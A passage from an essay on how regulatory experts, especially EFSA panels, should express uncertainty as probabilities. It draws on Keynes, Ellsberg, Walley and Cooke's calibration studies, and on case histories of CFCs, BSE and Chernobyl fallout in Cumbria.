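John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability*, published in the same year as Knight's book, distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it, meaning roughly how much relevant evidence there is. New relevant evidence may raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always increases the weight.

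His example was also a pair of urns. One contains black and white balls in equal numbers, and the other contains them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is 50% for both urns, but the evidence for that figure is weightier for the first.

The difference between the urns shows up once someone draws a ball, because a probability based on little evidence can change a lot when new evidence arrives. Suppose each urn holds 100 balls, and that every mixture from 0 to 100 white balls in the unknown urn seemed equally probable at the start. Someone draws a white ball from each urn and puts it back. The probability that the next ball is white is now 67% for the unknown urn and still 50% for the known urn. After ten white balls in a row from each, it is 92% for the unknown urn and still 50% for the known one, as long as one trusts the count.

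Keynes was not sure how much practical difference weight should make and could find no principle for deciding how much evidence to collect before acting. Weight can also increase while a panel's certainty falls, because, as Benford and colleagues observe, more evidence or more experts can raise issues that nobody had considered.

Terje Aven, a risk scientist at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has turned this into a criticism of how agencies report risk. He writes a probability as P(A | K), the probability of A given the background knowledge K. Two panels can both report 95%, even if one relies on thirty good studies and the other on one rat study and a chain of assumptions. Aven wants every probability to come with a judgement of how strong the knowledge is, based on whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether there is plenty of reliable data, whether experts agree and whether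 they understand the mechanism.

The difference doesn't matter to the official if she has to make a final decision today and cares only about the average result, but it does matter if she can wait. Take the earlier example of a limit that would cost €10 million and prevent €100 million of harm if the chemical is harmful, and suppose that the probability of harm is 8%. Without the limit, the expected harm is €8 million, less than the limit would cost, so she doesn't impose it.

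Suppose a laboratory offers a test that comes out positive for 80% of harmful chemicals and 10% of harmless ones. If the 8% comes from thin evidence, a positive result would raise it to 41% and a negative one would lower it to about 2%, so she would impose the limit only after a positive result. That happens 15.6% of the time, so the limit would cost her €1.56 million on average. There is also a 1.6% chance that the chemical is harmful and the test misses it, an expected harm of €1.6 million. The total is about €3.2 million, compared with €8 million without the test, so she should be willing to pay up to €4.8 million for it, provided that the delay does no harm. But an official who sees only "8%" can't tell whether the test is worth that much, because if the figure already rests on so many studies that another would not shift it, the test is worth nothing.

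EFSA's answer to Aven is to widen the range when the evidence is weaker. Benford and colleagues accept that ratings of evidence and agreement can help experts form a judgement, but think they mislead if used instead of a probability, because they don't tell the official how probable each answer is. This is a good argument against giving a rating alone. Aven asks for both, though, and a range cannot always replace a rating. Two panels may each reach "90 to 95%" from very different amounts of evidence, because a range shows where the experts think their probability lies but not how far the next study could move it.

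### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, published the best-known challenge to Savage in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody tells you. You draw one ball at random. Here are four bets on it:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
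| "Red" | €100 | €0 | €0 |
| "Black" | €0 | €100 | €0 |
| "Red or yellow" | €100 | €0 | €100 |
| "Black or yellow" | €0 | €100 | €100 |

Most people would rather bet on "red" than on "black", because they know that 30 balls are red and there might be no black ones. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow. Both choices seem prudent, but no single assignment of probabilities is consistent with both.

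Write P(red) for the person's probability of drawing red, and so on. Someone who prefers "red" to "black" must think that

P(red) > P(black).

Someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" must think that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

P(yellow) is on both sides, so it cancels, and what remains is

P(black) > P(red).

This contradicts the first line. It doesn't help to change the probabilities, because the two lines contradict each other whatever the numbers are.

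Ellsberg called what people avoid here "ambiguity", meaning poor information about how probable the outcomes are. Stirling uses the same word for disagreement over which outcomes matter. The possible outcomes of a draw from this urn are clear to everybody, so this case would fall under Knightian uncertainty in Stirling's matrix.

Savage's defenders say that the usual choices are a mistake. A yellow ball pays the same on both bets in each pair, so yellow should make no difference to your choice. Cooke cites a 1968 study in which business executives willingly corrected such choices once they understood the inconsistency. But Ellsberg reported that Savage himself, when tested, had wanted to make the same choices. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments for and against the rule about yellow, and few who had broken it changed their minds.

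Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, suggested another reply, which was to toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whatever the mixture, this gives you exactly one chance in three of winning, the same as betting on red, which should remove the fear of having picked a rigged colour. The method works if you are free to choose your colour, but an official assessing an untested chemical has no equivalent choice.

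The urn shows that many people, on reflection, treat a one-third probability they know differently from one they have had to assume. An agency that reports both as "33%" leaves out information those people would use. Experts can still give a number for thinly supported claims. One-third is a sensible probability for black, because you know nothing that favours black over yellow.

### Ranges, and what they cost

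In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley kept de Finetti's argument but replaced the single price with two, one at which a person will buy a ticket and a higher one at which they will sell it. An expert might pay up to €0.30 for the ticket on "harmless", sell it for no less than €0.60, and refuse to trade in between. The highest buying price is a lower bound on the probability and the lowest selling price is an upper bound, here 30% and 60%.

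The sure-loss argument still applies to such a person. Anyone willing to pay €0.60 for "harmless" and €0.60 for "harmful" loses €0.20. But the argument no longer shows that the two bounds must meet, because that conclusion depends on de Finetti's requirement that people buy and sell at the same price. An expert with one weak study has no obvious reason to accept that requirement.

Ellsberg's urn is easy to describe this way. The probability of red is exactly one-third, and the probability of black is between zero and two-thirds. The probability of "black or yellow" is exactly two-thirds, and the probability of "red or yellow" is between one-third and one. Someone who judges each bet by its lower bound will choose "red" over "black" (one-third against zero) and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" (two-thirds against one-third), as most people do.

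EFSA's ranges look like Walley's but mean something slightly different. EFSA assumes that the experts could narrow the range if they took more time, whereas for Walley there may be no more exact figure to find. A reader who has to act on the range will seldom notice the difference, but it affects what a stuck panel should do. The panel might keep deliberating on EFSA's reading but could be finished on Walley's.

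A range can also get wider when evidence arrives. In the earlier example of a test for liver damage, a panel that started with a range of 1 to 20% would go to 7 to 67% after one positive result, which is three times as wide. Only after a third positive result would the range be narrower than at the start. A panel that starts at 0 to 100% can never narrow its range this way, because Bayes' theorem leaves 0% at 0% and 100% at 100% whatever the tests show. Somebody has to judge on other grounds that the extremes are implausible.

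Cooke is impatient with this approach. If an expert thinks the probability of ice sheets adding more than a metre to sea level by 2100 is between 10 and 50%, he sees no reason why she shouldn't spread her belief over that interval and report the average. The usual answer is that she has no grounds for any particular spread. Cooke also finds it strange to be unsure of a probability yet precise about the two ends of its range, and he sees no principled way to combine the ranges of several experts.

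His practical complaints seem stronger to me than his complaint of principle. Spreading belief evenly over the interval would give a single figure, 30%, but that precision would come from the even spread rather than from the expert's knowledge of ice. He is right, though, that ranges grow quickly in a long calculation, as the earlier example with ten premises showed.

### Does refusing a number only hide one?

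Benford and colleagues argue that an official who gets no probability will act as if she had one. Strictly, this follows only for someone who satisfies Savage's conditions. The person who bets on "red" and on "black or yellow" has made two definite choices, but no probability of black explains both. Officials who lean towards caution when they know little often make choices of that kind.

An official who rejects the limit accepts the harm that will follow if the chemical is dangerous, so it is still reasonable to ask how probable that danger would have to be for her to change her mind. For the €10 million limit, the answer is 10% if she weighs the averages. If a panel can then put the probability below 5%, she has enough to keep rejecting the limit, however rough the figure. If the panel can only say 2 to 40%, she needs a rule for deciding when the evidence leaves both options open. Asking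 for the range at least tells her which situation she is in.

### "Any well-defined question" and "some relevant evidence"

EFSA's claim that experts can in principle give a probability for any well-defined question is hard to reconcile with its claim that nobody can give one without evidence. Savage's ideal person has a preference between any two bets, even bets on subjects they have never heard of.

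If you know nothing and split the chances evenly, the number you get depends on how you list the possibilities. Keynes, who named this approach the principle of indifference, also showed what is wrong with it. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, you might give 50% to "it is red", and by the same reasoning 50% to "it is black" and 50% to "it is blue". An opponent could then sell you a ticket on each colour, each paying €1 if correct, for €1.50 in total, and you could win back at most €1. To avoid that, you have to decide how many colours to count. Similarly, an untested chemical gets a 50% probability of being toxic if the possibilities are "toxic" and "not toxic", but two-thirds if they are "harms the liver", "harms the kidneys" and "harms neither". Both figures are coherent, and nothing in the betting theory favours either.

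So EFSA needs its condition about evidence, but can't get it from de Finetti or Savage. I think the two claims are compatible if they are about different things. A probability for any well-defined question would mean something, because people could later agree on who had won the bet, but whether a panel is entitled to publish one depends on what it knows. When the contaminants panel declined to quantify its uncertainty about whether PCNs damage DNA, it could still have named prices for the tickets, but it did not think it knew enough for the prices to be worth anybody's attention.

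EFSA's in-principle claim is therefore a weaker answer to Stirling than EFSA makes it sound. Stirling does not deny that an expert could state a probability, but he argues that in some states of knowledge there are no good grounds for one. By requiring evidence, EFSA has accepted that such states exist, so the remaining disagreement is about how often they occur.

EFSA's wording suggests that it thinks cases with too little evidence to support a probability are rare. Its condition, "at least some relevant evidence", is easy to meet. Benford and colleagues mention that learning about the toxicity of one chemical can reasonably change what an expert expects of an untested one with a similar structure. By that standard, almost every question that reaches EFSA has some relevant evidence. The condition rules out probabilities based on no evidence, but it does little to distinguish a 70% that deserves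 some trust from one that deserves hardly any.

It helps to ask experts what their reasons are, what result would change their minds, and by how much. But confident people can usually give reasons, so one would also like to know how such judgements have turned out in the past.

### How experts' probabilities have held up

Knight's remark about grouping one person's judgements is useful here. Cooke credits him with anticipating the modern practice of scoring experts, and Cooke developed one of the main methods for doing it, the Classical Model. Experts in such a study answer two sorts of question. As *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains, the "variables of interest" are the quantities the study is meant to estimate, which existing data and models cannot settle. The calibration questions come from the same field, but the researchers already know the answers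 or will learn them before the study ends.

A recent study of foodborne illness for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had 14 calibration questions. One told the experts that in 2016 inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef from 1,193 establishments for *Salmonella*, and asked how many were positive. The answer was 200. Each expert gave a middle estimate, a low figure with a 5% chance of being too high, and a high figure with a 5% chance of being too low.

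The researchers then give each expert two scores. The first is statistical accuracy, also called calibration. On ten questions, about nine of the true answers should fall between a well-calibrated expert's low and high figures. If five fall outside, the expert is probably poorly calibrated, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 attempts. The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges, since anybody can be accurate by saying that between zero and 11,277 samples were positive. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* describes how the World Health Organization used these scores to weight each expert's answers when it estimated the sources of foodborne diseases.

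*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) brings together 49 such studies done since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, on subjects including nuclear safety, ice sheets, volcanoes and public health. About three-quarters of the experts failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level, meaning a well-calibrated person would do as badly as they did less than 5% of the time. If all 530 had been well calibrated, about 27 would have failed by chance, but around 400 did. An earlier review, *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), covered 33 of these applications and found that less than one-third of the experts were statistically accurate. The two results are not independent, since the later collection grew out of the earlier one.

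That is a poor record for specialists answering questions in their own fields, and their actual calibration may be worse. Studies average about 12 calibration questions, which is too few to catch an expert whose ranges are only somewhat too narrow, so passing is weak evidence of good calibration.

Groups of experts do better than their members if researchers combine their estimates properly. On the ground beef question, the average of the 48 experts' middle estimates was 533. When the researchers combined the experts' whole ranges instead, the middle of the result was close to 200. Across all the studies, averaging middle estimates typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining whole ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with more weight on the experts with better scores. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) attributes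 the larger errors to occasional single-number forecasts that are wildly wrong. Adding experts makes the average of such forecasts worse, but it helps when the experts give probabilities.

To test whether weighting experts by score works, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using about 80% of the calibration questions in each study and checked the results on the rest. Weighting by score beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. But with only two or three questions left for checking, these tests are much better at ranking the two methods than at showing that either is accurate.

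Statisticians who reanalysed the older studies had suggested that some experts might score better only by luck, for example because of tiredness or the choice of questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took all the answers to each question in a study and dealt them out at random among the experts, so that each "expert" became a mix of several people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each study. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average accuracy should be above that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It was in 20. Some people do seem to be better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Cooke has an interest in this result because the method is his, but the data are public and others can repeat the test.

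This evidence applies only partly to an EFSA panel. The procedure that performs well combines separate ranges from experts whose judgements have been scored. An EFSA panel usually reaches its figure by discussion, and Benford and colleagues themselves warn that groups tend to be overconfident in judgements they reach by consensus. Most of the calibration questions also ask for a quantity, such as a number of samples, while a panel often gives a probability for a yes-or-no conclusion. The record is a reason to doubt any single expert's 95% and to want panels scored, but it doesn't measure how often EFSA's own 95% is right.

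Colson and Cooke acknowledge a more basic problem. People turn to experts when other data do not exist, which is also when the experts' answers are hardest to check. Researchers score experts on questions with known answers and have to assume that an expert who does well on those will also do well on questions whose answers are unknown. The US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted subjective probabilities in 1976 and, according to Cooke and colleagues, dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them.

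The gap is widest for rare events. The Classical Model checks how often the truth falls below or above a range that should contain it nine times in ten, so it tests chances of about 5% and provides almost no evidence about chances of 1 in 1,000. Testing those directly would take a great many cases. Suppose an expert says that each of a series of accidents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, when the real chance is 1 in 100. After ten cases there is a 90% chance that no accident has happened, and so no sign that the expert was wrong. Even a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident requires about 300 cases. If the event can happen only once, neither outcome would show whether the right figure had been 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

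## Checking for possibilities nobody has listed

Every calibration question in Cooke's studies names the quantity the expert has to estimate, such as the number of ground beef samples with *Salmonella*. An expert could do well on all of them and still miss a hazard that nobody had thought to ask about. Stirling's argument from ignorance is about such hazards.

In *Keep it complex* (*Nature*, 2010), Stirling describes ignorance as the state in which "we don't know what we don't know". His examples include the supposedly harmless chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and the brain disease that spread through British cattle. He writes that at first no official list of possible risks included these hazards, and only dissenters mentioned them. Experts who miss such warnings are likely to give overconfident advice, however carefully they work out the probabilities of everything else.

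Benford and colleagues restate this as a point of logic. They argue that nobody can give probabilities unless they can specify all the possibilities, because the probabilities of everything that could happen must add up to 100%. If a panel divides 100% among five outcomes and a sixth is possible, it has given the five too much probability in total.

They reply that a yes/no question needs no such list. You can give a probability that France will win the next World Cup without naming any other team, because "France doesn't win" covers all of them. Similarly, a panel can give a probability that a chemical will cause a particular harm without describing every other possible outcome. This answers the objection as they state it, but the panel still has to decide how probable "yes" is, and it usually does that by listing the ways the harm could happen.

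### Harm by an unlisted route

Suppose a company has invented a coating that keeps fruit fresh, and a panel asks whether it will raise hospital admissions among the people who eat it by more than 1 in 10,000 a year. The panel knows of three ways this could happen. The coating could damage the liver, set off allergies, or turn into something toxic when people cook the fruit. The panel judges each of these to be at most 1% probable, so the probability that at least one of them happens is at most 3%.

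It is tempting to report 3% as the answer, but the question was about hospital admissions, whatever causes them. If the coating makes people ill by killing useful bacteria in the gut, anyone who bet on "yes" has won. The correct limit is

P(harm) ≤ 1% + 1% + 1% + P(harm by an unlisted route).

If the last term could be as high as 5%, the limit is 8%, and most of that comes from dangers that nobody can describe.

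The reply to Stirling implies that the panel should include the last term, since the probability of "yes" covers every route to "yes". But Benford and colleagues also say that overall uncertainty cannot include unknown unknowns, and that every assessment describes what would apply if there were none. On that reading, the panel should leave the term out and report 3%. That 3% is like a bet that is called off, with the stakes returned, if harm comes by a route nobody thought of. Either figure is a legitimate probability, but an official who reads "at most 3%" can't tell which one the panel has given her.

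EFSA applies this condition to all scientific advice, but it matters much more for some products than for others. People have eaten beeswax for centuries, so a beeswax coating leaves less room for surprises than a new polymer. Benford and colleagues suggest that officials might treat novel issues differently from those with a long history of research. Officials would then have to guess how much the panel's list is missing. That is hard to reconcile with Benford and colleagues' view that such judgements are better made by the people who know the evidence, since here too those people are on the panel.

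Even when a panel cannot describe an unlisted route, it can sometimes find out how often such routes have turned up. Suppose that regulators have approved 200 similar coatings and that 4 of them later proved harmful in a way nobody had listed. That suggests about 2% for the last term, which would raise the limit from 3% to 5%. The 2% is probably too low, because some of the 200 may have dangers that nobody has found yet. The first product of its kind has no such record, so any figure for the last term rests on much less evidence.

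The panel's question also has to be about the right harm. If the coating washes into rivers and kills fish, even a perfect answer about hospital admissions would miss it.

### Updating the probability of "something else"

Philosophers of science call a hypothesis like "it does harm in some way we haven't thought of" a catch-all. Including it makes the probabilities add up to 100%, but it is awkward to use when new evidence arrives.

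To apply Bayes' theorem, you need to estimate how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Toxicologists can estimate how often a rat study would miss a coating that damages the liver. They cannot do this for a coating that causes harm by some unlisted route, because the answer depends on the route. Strictly, the theorem requires an average over all the unlisted routes, weighted by how probable each one is, and nobody can write down the routes or the weights.

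Say the panel gives 1% to each of the three listed routes, 3% to an unlisted one and 94% to "harmless", and assumes for simplicity that only one of these can be true. The company then feeds the coating to rats and finds nothing wrong. Harmless coatings would pass this study 90% of the time, and coatings with one of the listed dangers 20% of the time. Write U for an unlisted danger and E for the clean result. Then

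P(U | E) = 0.03 × P(E | U) ÷ [0.94 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.2 + 0.03 × P(E | U)].

If the study is as good at detecting unlisted dangers as listed ones, P(E | U) is 0.2 and the probability of an unlisted danger falls from 3% to 0.7%. If the study can't detect unlisted dangers at all, P(E | U) is 0.9 and the probability stays at about 3%. The total probability of harm falls from 6% to 1.4% in the first case and to 3.8% in the second.

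Because P(E | U) cannot be more than 1, the panel still knows that a clean result can't raise the probability of an unlisted danger above 3.4%. But if the study really cannot detect such dangers, repeating it won't lower their probability. After a second clean result, the listed routes would have a combined probability of about 0.15%, while the unlisted one would still be at 3%. Almost all the remaining probability of harm would then come from dangers the tests cannot find.

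A surprising result is harder to handle. Suppose the rats lose their fur, which would happen 1% of the time if the coating were harmless or had one of the listed dangers. Someone who thinks fur loss would be just as rare with an unlisted danger keeps the probability of an unlisted danger at 3%. Someone who thinks it would happen 10% of the time raises that probability to 24%. The panel has no evidence for choosing between them. In practice, toxicologists would look for an explanation, perhaps that the coating blocks the absorption of a vitamin, and add it to the list. This is sensible, but Bayes' theorem doesn't determine how much of the catch-all's probability the new explanation should get.

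The panel could avoid the catch-all by comparing only listed hypotheses. The clean study raises the odds of "harmless" against "damages the liver" from 94:1 to 423:1, and this calculation doesn't involve unlisted dangers. But the official needs to know the total probability of harm, including harm from unlisted dangers.

### How much people leave for "other"

If a panel does allow for unlisted routes, it is likely to give them too little probability. Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how a system can fail, with the failure at the top and its possible causes on branches below. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people trees for a car that fails to start, varied the number of branches between four and eight, and asked what share of failures each branch accounted for.

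The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People who saw it assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches, to which the first group had assigned about 39%. The second group should therefore have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14% and spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see. Professional mechanics did about as badly as everyone else.

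*Fault Trees* also reports that a cause seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two branches. A panel could therefore give liver damage a higher probability just because its list has separate entries for short-term and long-term damage.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow tested three possible explanations for the low figures for "other". People may find it hard to think of causes the tree doesn't show, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The results mainly supported the first explanation, and uncertainty about the branches added to the problem in some cases.

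The researchers in these experiments deliberately left out familiar causes, so the results cannot show how much a panel will underestimate a danger that is new to everyone. But if mechanics can forget about the ignition, toxicologists are unlikely to do better with something they have never seen. Right after their reply to Stirling, Benford and colleagues warn assessors not to underestimate the probability of answers that nobody has spelled out.

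Before anyone draws up the list, assessors can use past cases to set a probability for "other", meaning any possibility the list leaves out. They can also ask a second group to make its own list without seeing the first. If the second list contains several new possibilities, both are probably incomplete, but matching lists are only weak reassurance because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

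### Halocarbons and the ozone layer

*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) collects 14 histories of hazards that governments acted on too late. Stirling was one of its editors, so it is not independent support for his view. The first of its twelve lessons is to acknowledge ignorance as well as uncertainty and risk. But the European Environment Agency, which published the volume, distinguishes in its conclusions between some harms that people could not have foreseen and others that followed ignored warnings. Stirling's two examples are not equally good cases of ignorance.

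The best-known halocarbons are the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers introduced around 1930 as coolants for refrigerators. They hardly react with anything, so they don't burn or poison people. According to Richard Benedick, who led the American side in the negotiations to control them, "no one suspected" for decades that they could do any harm. But they are so stable that they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, as NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* explains, ultraviolet light releases their chlorine, which destroys ozone in a cycle of reactions. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the prediction that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer.

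If an EFSA panel had existed in 1935, it could have given a very low probability that CFCs from a leaking refrigerator would poison the household, and it would have been right. It could also have been asked whether the use of CFCs would raise the rate of any serious disease within a hundred years. That question is well defined and doesn't require a list of possible harms. The panel would have thought about poisoning, fire and suffocation, and would probably have answered "less than 1%". In 2001, Harremoës and colleagues expected ozone depletion to cause thousands of extra skin cancers over the next fifty years.

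This case supports the objection from ignorance. The 1935 panel could have stated a probability, as EFSA says, and its members could have correctly judged every danger they knew of. That probability would still have misled anyone who took it to cover all dangers.

There were some clues before 1974, though. In Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning*, Rowland says that chemists knew CFCs "would react eventually". He began to wonder where after hearing that the British scientist James Lovelock had found them in the atmosphere. Joe Farman, who led the team that discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that society had been developing so fast that it "overlooked indications" of the danger. Nobody in 1935 could have listed ozone loss, but a chemist could have pointed out that a gas that factories make in bulk and that nothing breaks down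 has to end up somewhere. That would have been a reason to give "something else" a higher probability for CFCs than for a chemical that decays in a week.

The list was still incomplete after 1974. A year later, the atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Scientists' models greatly underestimated the loss of ozone over Antarctica because they left out reactions on ice particles in polar clouds.

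### BSE

Gee (2014) quotes Farman's advice that policymakers must learn to recognise when understanding, "however rudimentary", has replaced ignorance. This happened in 1974 for CFCs and in 1986 for the danger to people from bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), as soon as vets identified the disease in cattle.

Nobody assessing cattle feed before BSE appeared could have named the disease, but they could have listed the broader danger that germs in animal remains might survive and spread through the feed. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone recount in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* that a Royal Commission recommended minimum processing standards for this reason in 1979, and that the incoming government dropped the proposal as too restrictive. In the mid-1970s, the US Department of Agriculture had decided that sheep and goats with scrapie, a similar brain disease, should not go into food or feed,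 partly because of a possible link with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease in people.

When British officials first learned of BSE, they realised that people might catch it, but thought the probability was low enough to accept. In early 1988, one of them told colleagues in the Ministry of Agriculture that "we cannot say there is no risk". An expert committee under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood first met that June, and insisted the same day that visibly sick cattle should no longer go into food. Its report of February 1989 said it was "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health, but that if this was wrong, the implications would be extremely serious.

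The committee had therefore considered the danger and judged it improbable, mainly because it thought BSE would probably behave like scrapie, which people had been exposed to for centuries without apparent harm. But van Zwanenberg and Millstone point out that experiments had already shown that once a strain of scrapie jumps to a new species, nobody can predict which other species it will infect. From 1990, vets found BSE in domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie. In March 1996, the government's advisers concluded that contaminated food was the most probable cause of a new form of CJD. *How the Mad Cow Disease Crisis Shook Britain* (Kennedy, 2024) links 232 human deaths to the outbreak.

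Aldy and Viscusi (2012) write in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows* that the authorities "failed to identify the risk to humans". The documents that van Zwanenberg and Millstone quote show that officials had identified the risk but did not take it seriously enough. So the danger BSE posed to people after 1986 doesn't support the argument from ignorance, although Stirling uses it that way. It better supports his other claim, that a danger may be known without any accepted basis for estimating its probability. Nobody knew which parts of a cow were infectious, how infectious they were, or whether there was a safe dose.

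Even so, an approximate probability might have helped. "Most unlikely" could have meant 1 in 20 or 1 in a million, and the difference mattered because some options were cheap. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that taking the 1,200 or so visibly sick cattle recorded by mid-1988 out of the food supply would have cost about £1.5 million. Slaughtering almost the whole national herd would have cost £12 billion to £15 billion. At a 1% probability of danger, removing the sick cattle was worthwhile if it would prevent at least £150 million of harm should the danger be real. The slaughter would have had to prevent at least £1.2 trillion.

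The Phillips Inquiry, which reported in October 2000, found that officials had lost sight of Southwood's warning and treated a provisional opinion as settled science. According to a passage quoted by EMFs.info, a website about electric and magnetic fields, most of the people handling BSE believed it posed no risk to humans but did not trust the public to be as calm about it. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone accuse the ministry of misrepresenting the evidence to protect beef sales. In May 1990, the government's advisory committee said that telling the public categorically that there was no risk could not be justified. The following month, the agriculture minister told Parliament there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".

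Under EFSA's present rules, Southwood's committee would have had to state its assumption, perhaps as "at most 5% probable, if BSE behaves like scrapie". Readers would then have known what to watch for, and the infected cats would have been a clear sign that the assumption might be wrong. Stating the assumption would probably not have stopped the minister, who already had advice that contradicted him.

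## Checking whether everyone is answering the same question

In the BSE crisis, officials, scientists and the public all worried that people who ate beef might catch a fatal disease, but they disagreed about how probable it was. In other disputes people disagree about what they want to find out, which Stirling calls ambiguity, and a careful probability from one side may then be of no use to the other. EFSA deals with ambiguity by insisting on a well-defined question, so it matters a lot who defines the question and what they leave out.

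### What the Cumbrian farmers needed to know

In May 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster onto the hills of northern England. Scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria. It said the ban would last only about three weeks, but then extended it indefinitely. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, describes what the hill farmers told him and his colleagues. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when he wrote, and the last British controls ended only in 2012.

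The three-week forecast relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't take it up. The hills have acid peat, where caesium stays available to roots, so the sheep kept eating it with the grass. Scientists had studied caesium in peat, but only to see how it moved physically, for example by erosion. It took them two years to find the mistake.

This case illustrates what Wynne (1992), in *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, calls indeterminacy. Scientific knowledge holds under certain conditions, which the world outside the study may not meet, partly because people don't behave as the scientists assumed. In *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP* (2019), a talk on the precautionary principle, he complains that experts forget these conditions and extrapolate far beyond them. One of the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* is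 that regulators should allow for real-world conditions. For example, a panel may be 95% sure that a pesticide won't harm farm workers who wear gloves, but it should be less sure about farm workers in general if a third of them don't wear gloves.

Under EFSA's method, the panel can either estimate how many workers wear gloves or report its 95% probability as conditional on all of them doing so. Benford and colleagues point out that an unquantified doubt may concern something officials can influence, such as whether people follow a rule. If the panel states the condition, officials can send inspectors to check that workers are wearing gloves.

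The caesium forecast is also a weaker objection to EFSA's method than it looks. Whether the lambs would be below the limit in three weeks was a well-defined question, and three weeks later everybody knew the answer. The scientists of 1986 offered reassurance without giving a probability or listing their uncertainties. If they had listed them, they might have noticed that their soil data came from the wrong kind of soil.

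But the farmers also had a different question, which was whether to sell their own lambs or wait. They normally sold in late summer and autumn, before the grass in the valleys ran out. Under the government's scheme, a farmer could sell contaminated lambs if he marked them, but the price of marked lambs had collapsed. If he kept them, he had to buy feed or watch them starve. Scientists advised waiting, and some farmers who waited lost their compensation because they had not sold in time. Contamination varied within a valley and even within a farm, while the official figures covered larger areas. A farmer would have learned little about his own flock from even a well-founded 90% probability that the average lamb in the area would soon pass the test.

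The farmers also knew things that the scientists didn't. In one experiment, scientists spread the mineral bentonite on the ground to see if it would bind the caesium, and fenced groups of sheep into separate plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

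This shows that people without scientific training can know which assumptions are false. It doesn't make the farmers right about everything. Many of them told Wynne's interviewers that the scientists were conspiring with a government that wanted to destroy hill farming, and their knowledge of sheep is not evidence for that.

### A wider circle of reviewers

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, developed a general version of this point in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), which deals with problems where the facts are uncertain, people dispute the values, the stakes are high and the decision is urgent. They sort problems by how uncertain the science is and how much depends on the decision. When both are low, ordinary applied science and its usual peer review are enough. When one or both are moderate, the problem needs the judgement of a professional, such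 as a surgeon or an engineer. When either is very high, they call the work "post-normal science" and argue that scientists alone can't judge its quality. They want an "extended peer community" that includes anyone with a stake who is willing to discuss the matter, and they expect these people to bring relevant facts of their own.

There are two reasons to do this, and they need different evidence. The first is that outsiders catch mistakes, as the farmers did with the fences, which people can check case by case. The second is that those who bear a risk have a right to help define it, even if they never catch a mistake.

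Neither reason counts against using numbers. Funtowicz and Ravetz themselves devised NUSAP, a system for publishing a figure with ratings of its quality, and Benford and colleagues include it among the methods EFSA panels can use.

### Mapping the disagreement over a genetically modified crop

Stirling went further and used numbers to study ambiguity itself. For *Rethinking risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 1999), he worked with Sue Mayer of GeneWatch, a British group that scrutinises genetic technologies. Unilever paid for the project after consulting environmental and consumer groups. According to *Multicriteria Mapping*, a University of Sussex web page about the method, the researchers interviewed twelve leading figures from companies that produced genetically modified crops, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, universities and environmental organisations.

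One study used multi-criteria mapping to compare ways of growing oilseed rape in Britain, with and without genetic modification. In this method, everyone judges the same core options and can add others. Each person chooses their own criteria, such as yield or harm to wildlife, and gives every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each criterion, saying what the difference depends on. They then weight each criterion by how much it matters. Multiplying the scores by the weights and adding up the results gives that person's ranking of the options.

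In an invented example, a plant breeder and an ecologist agree on every pessimistic score out of 100, but the breeder gives 80% of the weight to the harvest and 20% to wildlife, while the ecologist gives 40% to the harvest and 60% to wildlife.

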